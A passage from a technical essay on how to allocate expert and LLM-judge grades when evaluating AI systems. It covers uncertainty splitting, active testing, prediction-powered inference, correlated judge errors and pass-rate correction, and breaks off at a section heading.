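The running example, where graders are wrong 10.5% of the time on average, is closer to Uy's conditions than to those of Khosla and colleagues. But Uy's results come from simulated errors, three small prediction tasks and a classifier with too few parameters to memorise many wrong labels. They show that moderate noise doesn't always ruin uncertainty sampling, but they don't show how well it works with a neural network trained on real disagreement.

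Even without noise, whether margin selection helps can depend on the performance measure. On the telescope data with correct labels, it raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points at 120 labels, but it lowered the share of true signals found by 3.2 points at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms and by 9.2 points at one that allowed 10%. An evaluator who trains a model to flag bad responses with few false alarms should therefore compare selection rules at the false-alarm rate they intend to allow.

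### Splitting an LLM judge's uncertainty

BALD needs a model that represents its own epistemic uncertainty, but an LLM judge accessed through an API returns only its output. Lail adds a small statistical model to fill this gap. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide over the possible labels, and the statistical model determines how many expert labels that prediction is worth. This number, λ, measures trust in the prediction.

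Formally, the belief about the pool's division is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Updating it only takes addition:

$$\alpha = \lambda \hat q + c, \qquad \alpha_0 = \lambda + n$$

Here q̂ is the judge's prediction, c holds the counts of each expert label so far, n is their total, and α/α₀ is the current estimate of the division. A regression sets λ from features of the item, such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely the item resembles labelled ones. The expert labels already collected are enough to fit the regression.

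An example shows why the total evidence, α₀, matters. Suppose each of the judge's predictions counts as much as five labels. The judge predicted that 80% of experts would pass answer A, which no expert has graded. It predicted that 50% would pass answer B, and ten experts have since split five to five.

| Answer | Estimated pass rate | Total evidence α₀ | Total entropy | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
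| A | 80% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.084 |
| B | 50% | 15 | 0.69 | 0.032 |

Selecting by entropy means B is graded by an eleventh expert, while selecting by the epistemic score means A is graded by its first. Entropy depends only on the estimated pass rate, so it can be the same for an item with a well-established split among experts and an item whose pass rate is a guess.

Lail first tested whether the components measure what they should, using the judge's predictions for 500 dice described in the opening section. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to nearly complete. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the die. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness. The separation worked, but Lail gave the regression each die's description type, which is a better clue to the judge's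 ignorance than most evaluators would have.

Sending the judge's least confident predictions for more labels did no better than choosing predictions at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge's confidence averaged 90.9 when the description contained no information about the die and 14.8 when it was nearly complete.

The second experiment used real disagreement from ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Lail drew expert labels from half of each item's labels and measured error against the other half. Each item started with zero to ten expert labels, and each selection rule then chose 10% of the items to receive more. An item's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares of each label, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

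| Selection rule | Total error removed, 311 items |
|---|---|
| Epistemic part (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Expected reduction in squared error | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |

The epistemic score removed 83% more error than entropy, which did no better than random selection. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well as the epistemic score, with a difference of 0.7 (interval −6.3 to +7.1).

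Lail's planned main comparison was between expected reduction in squared error and entropy. Expected reduction had an advantage of 4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to +9.4, so the result was inconclusive. The 15.0 figure comes from one of seven rules compared, and Lail labels it exploratory. The epistemic score's advantage over entropy grew to 12.8 when 20% of the items could be chosen, but was inconclusive when the limit was below 10%.

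The tie occurred because the regression gave every prediction nearly the same trust, equivalent to about five labels. The total evidence was therefore roughly 5 + n, where n is the number of labels, and depended almost entirely on n. Trust has the same role as σ²/τ² in the BALD formula for the running example, which also ranks items by their number of grades if they all have the same ratio. The experiment is good evidence for taking existing labels into account. It provides little evidence that an evaluator can tell where a judge is less reliable, because this judge was about equally unreliable everywhere.

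The result also depends on items starting with different numbers of labels. In Lail's simulations, when items differed only in their number of labels, entropy selection achieved about two-thirds of the error reduction that the best choice would have. When all items had the same trust and the same number of labels, entropy and the epistemic score did equally well.

### How the split fails

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that common methods for neural networks gave estimates so strongly correlated that they measured nearly the same thing. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reported a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10. If both estimates rank the items the same way, selecting by the epistemic one is no better than selecting by the total.

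*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that correlation between the two components doesn't prove that the split failed, since the items that graders dispute may also be the ones the model knows least about. It proposes a stricter test, in which a change in one component must leave the other unchanged. That test is too strict for grades, because even a perfect split would show more epistemic uncertainty where grades are noisier. In the running example, both categories start with the same uncertainty about item scores, but the first grade removes much less of it for a contested item.

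The method used to estimate uncertainty also matters. Evidential networks are designed to learn both kinds of uncertainty in a single network, while ensembles train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods recognise images unlike their training data, a standard test of epistemic uncertainty. Evidential networks were among the worst, and ensembles did much better.

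A model can also lack the information it needs to estimate how much to trust each prediction. Lail simulated judges whose predictions varied in quality and whose stated confidence ranged from accurate to misleading. When confidence was accurate, the epistemic score's advantage over entropy was about 50 percentage points of the achievable error reduction. The advantage was just as large when confidence was fully inverted, because the regression learned to reverse it. When confidence carried no information, the advantage fell to 3.6 points. Adding a moderately good measure of how familiar each item was, taken from outside the judge, raised the advantage to 23.5 points.

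The hardest failure to notice comes from a judge that is confident and wrong. Suppose a judge predicts that 99% of experts would pass an answer that nearly all of them would fail, and the regression gives the prediction as much weight as 50 labels. The epistemic part is then only 0.007 nats, less than a tenth of the value for answer A, and entropy is also low. Neither rule would select the answer, so the evaluator would never collect the grade that reveals the mistake. On ChaosNLI, the judge's average error was about three times what sampling noise among the annotators would produce, yet its stated confidence averaged 90.

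### Which rule to use when the split is doubtful

An evaluator who can't check the split should count grades instead:

1. Give each category a fixed share of the budget, so that a noisy category can't absorb all of it.
2. Within each category, grade the items with the fewest grades first, and choose at random among ties.
3. Set some grades aside for randomly chosen items that the model or judge is confident about.

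If the budget doesn't cover every item once, the second step amounts to random selection within categories. This gives up the gains that Uy found for margin selection, but those were at most 1.8 points on average. An evaluator who wants them can use margin selection within a category whose items are about equally noisy. Noise then adds roughly the same amount to every item's total uncertainty, so it has little effect on the ranking. Margin selection across categories would select the contested items first.

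The third step doesn't need many grades. If 5% of the confident predictions are wrong, grading a random sample of 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, assuming the graders judge those items correctly. Rarer errors require more grades, which matters most for safety judges that confidently pass harmful responses.

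## Using a cheap judge to decide which items get an expensive grade

An LLM judge can grade a whole suite for the price of a few expert grades, but its average grade may be wrong. To estimate the average grade that experts would give, an evaluator can have the judge grade every item and pay experts to grade some of them. The judge's grades can help the evaluator choose which items to send to the experts, and can substitute for the missing expert grades.

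### Sampling by expected loss

Choosing test items this way goes back to *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), which estimates a trained model's average loss when correct labels are expensive. An item's loss is the size of the model's error on it. Items with large losses contribute most to the average, so the method aims to label them more often. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts the missing labels, and the method selects each item with probability proportional to the loss that these predictions imply.

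A plain average of the labelled items would then overstate the loss, because the selected items are harder than the rest. The same selection bias lowered the pass rate from 69.6% to 65.2% when the evaluator in the running example pooled grades from a sample with too many contested items. Kossen and colleagues remove it by giving less weight to items that were more likely to be selected. Suppose the evaluator buys M labels for a pool of N items. If k items are still unlabelled and the next one selected had probability q, its weight is

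$$v = 1 + \frac{N-M}{k-1}\left(\frac{1}{kq} - 1\right)$$

Under random sampling, q is 1/k and every weight is 1. In a large pool, an item with twice that probability gets a weight of about one half.

If the evaluator already knew every loss, a single label would be enough. Suppose two items have losses of 1 and 3. Sampling in proportion to loss selects them with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so their weights are 2 and 2/3. Either item then gives a weighted loss of 2, which is the correct average.

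When losses are uncertain, expected loss is no longer the best guide to which items to grade. In the running example, a failed item has a loss of 1 and a passed item a loss of 0. Contested items fail 50% of the time and clear items 11%, so sampling by expected loss gives the contested category 82% of the 1,000 grades. The standard error of the suite's pass rate is then 1.45 percentage points, the same as for items drawn at random from the whole suite, because the few failures among clear items now have a weight of 2.8 each, which cancels the benefit of grading more contested items. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the square root of the expected squared loss. That gives contested items 68% of the grades and lowers the standard error to 1.33 points. The even split described earlier reached 1.32 points just by averaging each category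 separately.

Using ensembles of networks as surrogates to evaluate image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler data sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In a test on clothing images with little training data, sampling by a standard network's uncertainty did worse than random sampling. This method is unlikely to select items that the network gets confidently wrong, which have the largest losses.

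They also tried mutual information, the quantity the BALD rule uses. It did worse than the tested model's total uncertainty because it leaves out the noise. Noisy items still contribute to an average, so the evaluator has to measure their contribution.

### Filling in the missing grades

Active testing uses predictions only to choose items, whereas prediction-powered inference uses them in the estimate. It averages a model's predictions over all items and corrects that average with a small sample of trusted labels. Zrnic and Candès (2024) combined this correction with selective labelling and called the result active statistical inference. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a cheap grader and an expensive one.

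Let G be the judge's grade of an item and H the grade an expert would give. The evaluator sends the item to an expert with probability π. The variable ξ is 1 if the expert grades the item and 0 otherwise. Each item then contributes

$$\Delta = G + (H - G)\,\frac{\xi}{\pi}$$

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. It is unbiased because ξ equals 1 with probability π, so ξ/π averages 1. The expected contribution is therefore G + (H − G) = H, whatever the judge's grade was.

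For example, suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9, an expert would fail it with a grade of 0, and π is 0.1. Nine times in ten the expert doesn't see the answer, and it contributes 0.9. One time in ten the expert grades it, and it contributes 0.9 − 0.9/0.1 = −8.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 8.1 = 0, which is the expert's grade.

The judge can be lenient, or wrong about one kind of item, without biasing the result. By contrast, correcting the judge's pass rate by its sensitivity and specificity works only if error rates measured elsewhere also hold for the suite. However, any bias the experts share remains in the estimate. A poor judge also makes the estimate noisier. The evaluator can limit this by multiplying G by a factor λ below 1 when the judge's grades correlate only weakly with the experts'. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues apply this factor to losses and show that, if the two sources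 have similar variances, the full correction (λ = 1) reduces the variance of the estimate when their correlation is above one half. Half the correction (λ = 0.5) reduces it when the correlation is above one quarter.

### Which items the expert should grade

How much an expert grade helps depends on how far the judge's grade is likely to be from it. Let u(x) be the judge's expected squared error on item x, measured against a single expert grade. With T items, the variance of the estimate is

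$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\mathrm{Var}(H) + \mathbb{E}\left[u(x)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(x)} - 1\right)\right]\right)$$

The first term is what would remain if experts graded everything, and the second is the price of grading only some items.

With a fixed number of expert grades, the average of π is fixed too, so the evaluator can only change the average of u/π. Raising π a little on one item reduces that item's u/π at the rate u/π². As in the earlier allocation problems, the best choice makes this rate the same for every item. Hence

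$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{u(x)}$$

which is Neyman allocation with the judge's typical error in place of the standard deviation.

The judge's error has two sources. If the item score is s and the noise of a single expert grade has variance σ², then

$$u = (s - G)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Even a judge that predicts every item's score exactly can't predict which expert will dissent, so u never falls below σ². Experts should therefore grade contested items more often, even if the judge is right about them. This is correct because the noise in the expert grades goes directly into the average, although it would be a mistake to select items for their noise when training a model.

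Suppose the judge in the running example predicts every item score exactly, and the evaluator has 10,000 items and 1,000 expert grades. Then u is 0.01 for clear items and 0.16 for contested ones. Giving every item a 10% chance of an expert grade makes the average of u/π equal to 0.085/0.1 = 0.85. The square-root rule gives clear items a 4% chance and contested ones a 16% chance, which lowers the average by 26%, to 0.625. The standard error of the suite average falls from 0.99 to 0.87 percentage points. Without a judge, an even split of 1,000 expert grades gives a standard error of 1.32 points.

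The contested category now gets 80% of the expert grades. Without a judge, that share did worse than an even split because too few clear items were graded. The judge now accounts for the differences between items, so only noise remains for the expert grades to average out. If the judge predicted only each category's pass rate, u would be 0.10 and 0.25, the contested share would return to 61%, and selection would save only 5%. The better the judge is at telling items apart, the more the allocation should depend on noise alone.

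### How many expert grades to buy

Experts are expensive, so the evaluator also has to decide how many items they should grade. Suppose every item has the same probability p of an expert grade. Let c_g be the cost of a judge's grade, c_h the cost of an expert's, and M the judge's average squared error. A budget B covers B/(c_g + p c_h) items, so the variance is

$$\frac{(c_g + p\,c_h)\left(\mathrm{Var}(H) - M + M/p\right)}{B}$$

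Multiplying out leaves one term that grows with p and one that shrinks. As with the number of repeat grades per item, the sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the rate that Angelopoulos and colleagues derive:

$$p^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{\mathrm{Var}(H) - M}}$$

If the judge's squared error is 0.05, the variance of expert grades is 0.25, and an expert costs 100 times as much as the judge, then p* = √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20) = 0.05, so experts should grade 5% of the items. The budget for 1,000 expert grades would then cover 16,667 judged items, with experts also grading about 833 of them. The standard error would be 0.85 percentage points, compared with 1.58 from expert grades alone, and matching the accuracy of the 1,000 expert grades would take only 29% of the money. Using half or twice p* on the same budget raises the variance by only 7%.

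With these costs, the formula stops applying once the judge's squared error exceeds 0.2475, and the evaluator should then use experts alone. Giving every item the average grade has a squared error of 0.25, so a useful judge has to do better than that. A lenient judge may fail to do so even if it ranks answers well, because leniency adds to its squared error. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore first recalibrate the judge with a fitted curve that turns its scores into probabilities.

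They also derive the cost-optimal version of the square-root rule. An item's chance of going to the expert is √u times a constant, capped at 1. The constant and the value of u at which the cap takes effect depend on the costs and on how u is distributed, and a simple search finds that value. In the running example with a 1 to 100 cost ratio, experts would grade about 3% of clear items and 11% of contested ones.

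### Estimating the judge's error

All of these formulas use quantities that the evaluator doesn't know in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested two ways of getting them. In the first, they took the settings from comparisons between other models and applied them to 1,073 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. The cheap judge was Gemma 3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict the expensive grader's preferences. They set u to G(1 − G), which is correct for pass/fail grades if G is the true probability of a pass. Selective grading reached a typical error of 0.05 at about 40% of the cost of using the expensive grader alone.

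Those expensive grades also came from a language model. Each was the majority verdict of ten calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash. A small model may predict a larger model more easily than it predicts people, so savings with human experts could be lower. Most of the saving came from combining the two graders at a fixed rate. Selecting items by u added much only when the data included only the quarter of comparisons with the lowest estimated uncertainty and the quarter with the highest.

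The second method is for a cold start, when there are no earlier evaluations. The expensive grader graded the first 200 items, and the method used those grades to estimate the judge's error, the grade variance and the recalibration curve. In one of the test sets, humans had graded whether a question-answering system's answers were correct and supported by the cited text. The combined estimates still beat expert grades alone, but the absolute gain was smaller than with settings from earlier evaluations, and selecting items by u again improved little on a fixed rate. For comparison, Angelopoulos and colleagues ran a rule that used the judge's actual error on each item. It often did much better, so the weak point was the estimate of u.

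In the running example, the pilot's 200 grades could serve the same purpose. Averaging (H − G)² within a category gives a usable u for the whole category. This is cruder than estimating u for each item, but it doesn't rely on the judge's confidence being right.

Pass/fail grades also limit the possible gain. Selection helps when the judge is accurate on some items and poor on others. But if the judge is rarely wrong, its squared error can't vary much between items, and if it is wrong on nearly every item, the experts can skip only a few.

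### When the judge is confidently wrong

A rule based on the judge's confidence gives the answers the judge is surest about the smallest probability of being graded. If the judge is wrong about one of them and an expert grades it, the correction is very large. Suppose the judge in the running example gives some answers a 99.9% chance of passing when experts would always fail them. The formula G(1 − G) sets u to 0.001, so π is only 0.0126. If an expert grades one of these answers, the correction is −0.999/0.0126 = −79, which lowers the average over 10,000 items by 0.8 percentage points.

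More likely, no expert grades the answer and the estimate stays too high. If such answers make up 1% of the suite, experts will grade about one of the 100, and there is a 28% chance that they grade none. In that case, the estimated pass rate is about one point too high, and the problem can't be detected from the collected grades.

The usual safeguard is to mix the rule with uniform sampling. If p is the average rate of expert grading and λ now stands for the uniform share of the mixture, then

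$$\pi_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\,\pi + \lambda\,p$$

No weight can then exceed 1/(λp). With half of the mixture uniform and p = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 20. The table shows the standard error of the suite average, in percentage points, for 10,000 judged items and about 1,000 expert grades.

| Sampling rule | Judge knows every score | 1% confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.99 | 1.03 |
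| Proportional to √u | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| Half of each | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The mixture keeps most of the gain when the judge is right and does slightly better than uniform sampling when the judge is wrong. Errors on one item in a hundred are enough to move the pure square-root rule from the best of the three to the worst.

Kossen et al. and Ashouritaklimi et al. also set a minimum probability for every item. But in their main image experiments they report the median squared error over many runs, which is barely affected by the occasional run in which a huge weight ruins the estimate. An evaluator who gets only one run should therefore also look at the mean squared error.

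### Does selection beat uniform sampling?

Zrnic and Candès used a mixture that was half uniform sampling. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's public code on the same data, a US survey taken after the 2020 election, and varied only the mixture. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the half-uniform mixture. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and an artificial data set, uniform sampling was again comparable and often slightly better.

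Sfyraki and Wang then proved that a rule that sets the probability of a label before looking at the current item converges to the highest constant rate the budget allows, even if it learns from all earlier items. This follows from the variance formula. If π can't depend on the item, the average of u/π is the average of u divided by the rate, so the only way to lower it is to collect more labels. The theorem therefore doesn't address whether looking at the item helps. The evidence against that comes only from the experiments, where the mixture rule looked at each item and still gained nothing.

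A gain could be hard to see in such a comparison. In the table above, the half-and-half rule has a standard error only 9% below that of uniform sampling, even though the judge is perfect and the noise differs 16-fold between categories. With an unreliable estimate of u, the difference could easily disappear. In the experiments, the mixture rule and Sfyraki and Wang's own rule both produced narrower intervals than uniform sampling with a fixed prediction model. Better predictions are a more plausible explanation than better selection, because both rules used a model that was retrained as labels came in, and Sfyraki and Wang's rule ignored the current item.

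Ashouritaklimi and colleagues got results more favourable to selection. They estimated a model's average loss on four regression data sets and two image collections, using up to 500 labels in each of 1,000 trials. Their method combines the weights of active testing with corrections from a strong prediction model, and selects items by the likely size of their corrected loss. It usually had the lowest error, and in a separate test on four of the data sets it beat random sampling with a similar correction. But on the image collections, active testing without the correction did worse than random sampling, probably because the surrogate tracked the true losses poorly. The correction leaves smaller errors for the weights to multiply, so mistakes in the selection probabilities matter less.

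### Sorting items by the judge's score

Random sampling from the whole pool is a weak baseline, because an evaluator can use the judge's grades in a simpler way. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by the judge's score and sends the same fraction of each bin to experts. The estimate is the average of the bins' mean expert grades, weighted by bin size. In the running example, the perfect judge produces four bins, with scores of 0.01, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.99. Grading 10% of each bin gives a standard error of 0.99 percentage points, the same as the correction formula with uniform sampling. The judge's scores affect the estimate only through the bins, and raising every score by the same amount would leave the bins unchanged.

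In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared more elaborate methods with this one. They took data sets with complete human grades, hid the grades, and let each method reveal a limited number. Three contain human preferences between chatbot answers. The fourth, AttributedQA, has 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, graded on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. Most comparisons revealed a quarter of the grades and used ten bins per group of items.

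On the preference data, sampling without bins had a squared error 7% to 62% higher than the reference. With bins, even the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores, which Liu and colleagues computed in each bin from the complete human grades, lowered the squared error by only 1% to 5%. Without bins, fitted corrections lowered it by as much as 38%. Binning and correction use mostly the same information, so a large gain over plain random sampling may disappear when the baseline uses bins.

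Giving some bins more grades than others had larger effects, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues used the judge's scores to estimate how much the human grades in each bin would vary, and set each bin's share of the grades from that estimate. This lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase.

The largest increase came from the judge's overconfidence. In that system's top bin, the judge gave every answer a probability of passing close to 1, but humans passed only 77%. The rule cut the bin's quota from 25 grades to 5, which made the bin's contribution to the variance about six times as large. For the system with the largest reduction, the judge's low scores were reliable. All the human grades in the five lowest bins were the same, so the rule was right to move grades elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues sharpened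 the judge's probabilities, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests. Softening the probabilities lowered the error in 20, mostly by moving the quotas closer to equal fractions.

A pilot can reveal which bins are more variable than the judge's scores suggest, but it uses some of the available grades. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of theirs on one. When they pooled all the grades in each bin, quotas learned from the pilot did worse for all 19 systems than quotas based on the judge's scores. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better than the judge's quotas for 17 systems, typically reducing squared error by 7%, but on the preference data it did better in only one of eight set-ups.

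With the averaged quotas, nominal 95% confidence intervals also contained the true value in only 88% to 94% of runs. A bin whose pilot grades happen to agree gets few further grades, so those pilot grades keep a large influence on the average, and the bin's estimated variance stays too low. This is a milder form of the starvation that affected the greedy allocation rules.

How well methods that pick individual items did depended on the baseline. A recent version of active inference, meant to tolerate poor estimates of u, beat uniform sampling with the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling within bins for only four. A simpler version of active inference beat proportional sampling within bins for seven. The recent version controls only the expected number of grades, and it went over budget in about 48% of runs.

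Liu and colleagues recommend starting with equal fractions from five to ten bins, or fewer if the budget is small, because each bin needs enough grades to estimate its variance. In the running example, an evaluator could bin clear and contested items separately. The noise measured in the pilot, rather than the judge's confidence, would then justify moving grades towards the contested bins. If historical expert grades of similar items exist, the evaluator can test several quotas on them before buying new grades.

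The replay should measure whatever the evaluator will report. The quotas that lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems made it harder to identify the best one. With 250 grades per system, the true winner was identified in 97.2% of runs using these quotas, compared with 99.1% using equal fractions. Picking a winner depends on errors in the differences between systems. When two systems are graded on the same questions, part of the error is common to both and cancels. The unequal quotas reduced this overlap. They also made the estimates for the leading system and its closest rivals less precise, even though most of the other estimates improved.

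## When a grader's errors depend on the item

A grader can be accurate on one kind of item and biased on another. For example, an LLM judge may grade factual answers correctly but be too strict with borderline medical advice. Such differences affect both how an evaluator should spend the budget and how to correct the judge's grades.

### How far regrading helps

As the opening section explained, n grades that share a bias b have an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. Here b includes both a grader's general leniency and any reaction to that particular item. With b = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, the noise equals the bias at 16 grades:

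| Grades n | b² | σ²/n | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.11 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |

The first 16 grades reduce the typical error by two-thirds. The next 240 reduce it by only another quarter.

Bias also limits the accuracy of an average. A single grade of a new contested item has a variance of 0.25, so the standard error of the category average falls to 0.1 after 25 items and 0.02 after 500. But if the judge is too strict by 0.1 on contested items, the average will still be about 0.1 too low after 500 items.

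### When low noise comes with bias

Rules that allocate grades by variance do not account for bias. Suppose two judges cost the same and score answers from 0 to 1. Judge A has a σ of 0.1 and a bias of 0.2, while judge B has a σ of 0.4 and no bias. The rule that Lee and colleagues derived for several judges picks the one with the lowest product of cost and variance, which is judge A. But with four or more grades, judge B has the lower expected squared error. After 16 grades, the error is 0.010 for judge B and 0.041 for judge A. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that assuming unbiased judges is an idealisation, which may hold approximately after calibration.

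With pass/fail grades, bias can reduce noise. If experts split evenly on an answer, its score is 0.5 and the variance of a grade is 0.25. A judge that passes the same answer in 99% of calls has a variance of about 0.01. A rule designed to keep the largest error small would give this answer one twenty-fifth as many grades as it would if the judge split evenly, even though the judge's average is off by 0.49.

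The same rule gives the most grades to items with an ambiguous rubric. Suppose a response passes if it "mentions side effects". Half the graders think one side effect is enough, and the other half expect all the common ones. A response that mentions only one will pass half the time, so it gets 25 times as many grades as a clear item. The evaluator learns from those grades only that graders are evenly split on how to read the criterion, and could learn the same thing by asking a few of them for their reasons.

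### How many judges a panel is worth

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of k judges has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

The part vρ doesn't depend on k, so shared mistakes set a floor in the same way as bias. The panel is as good as

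$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. The earlier design with four judges per contested item had a standard error of 0.20 for one item's score. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.32.

This correlation depends on whose score the evaluator wants. The LLM judges' shared mistakes count as errors if the target is the score experts would give, but they are part of the item score if the target is the judges' own average grade. The correlation must also be between errors, not grades. In the running example, two independent graders' grades of clear items have a correlation of 0.9 only because the answers differ in quality. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates a ceiling of about two judges from an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 judges, but this appears to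 be a correlation between scores, so the true ceiling could be higher.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the errors of nine LLM judges from seven model families by comparing their labels for ChaosNLI sentence pairs with the majority vote of 100 people. On the main collection, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five of the nine were equivalent to 1.96. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Methods that weight judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation.

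Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included newer models. These are three of their panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, where judges have to pick the better of two responses:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
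| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six frontier models and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

The effective number measures how much the judges repeat each other, not how accurate they are. Three frontier judges with an effective number of 1.41 were far more accurate than ten weak judges with an effective number of 3.75, although part of the gap comes from counting ties as errors. Accuracy also depended on the items. On 300 safety comparisons from another data set, the same three frontier judges averaged only 71%, and their error correlation was 0.60.

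Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the error correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer.

Repeat calls to one judge are even less independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven open models each checked every answer ten times against a reference solution. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten calls were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

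Treating every vote as a separate observation also makes differences look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category and tested whether ten judges preferred the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. The difference was real in this case. If there had been no difference, a test that understated the variance by their estimated factor of 2.85 would still have given a significant result about 25% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging the votes on each item before testing avoids the problem.

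### Separating severity from item type

To find out whether a judge is severe in general or only on some items, an evaluator can fit a generalised linear model. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out this approach at the UK AI Security Institute. Adapted to pass/fail grades and categories of items, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{pass})}{1-P(\text{pass})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{category}} + \beta_{\text{grader, category}}$$

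The grader term measures a grader's general severity, and the last term measures how that severity changes with the category. Dubois and colleagues recommend fitting the model with and without a given term and checking which version predicts held-out grades better. At least one grader has to be a trusted human, because a model fitted only to LLM judges measures their severity only relative to each other.

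Because the model uses a logarithm, the same change in the left-hand side can change pass rates by different amounts. Suppose a judge's severity lowers the left-hand side by 1 for every item. In the running example, the judge's pass rate is then 16 percentage points too low for contested items but only 1.6 points too low for clear ones, because pass probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change. The last term is zero even though the bias in percentage points differs tenfold. An evaluator who corrects pass rates therefore needs each category's bias in percentage points, regardless of the model's interaction estimates.

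The model can also show why graders disagree. In one example by Dubois and colleagues, agreement between graders was worse than chance. Agreement rose substantially after they subtracted each grader's severity, so the graders had mostly disagreed about how high to score, not which answers were better. All the data in the paper are simulated, so the paper shows how to look for biases but not how large real ones are.

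Studies of real judges have found large differences between item types. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that writing style strongly affected two models' essay grades but hardly affected their maths and programming grades. The maths grades may still have been poor, since nearly all of them were close to full marks and they barely correlated with human grades. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked whether recommended products existed in a catalogue was wrong 2.3% of the time for films, 7.5% for Yelp listings and 21.8% for Amazon products.

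### Correcting a pass rate

If the evaluator knows how often a judge errs, the judge's pass rate can be corrected. Let θ be the share of answers that deserve to pass, which here means that most experts would pass them. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the probability that it passes such an answer, and its specificity q₀ is the probability that it fails one that deserves to fail. The judge's pass rate is then

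$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges. They estimate q₁ from m₁ answers that experts passed and q₀ from m₀ answers that experts failed. With n judged answers, the variance is approximately

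$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Collecting more judge grades shrinks only the first term in the brackets. Dividing by J² makes the result very uncertain when the judge is weak. The standard error is twice what the bracket alone would give at J = 0.5, and five times at J = 0.2.

### Why one correction misleads

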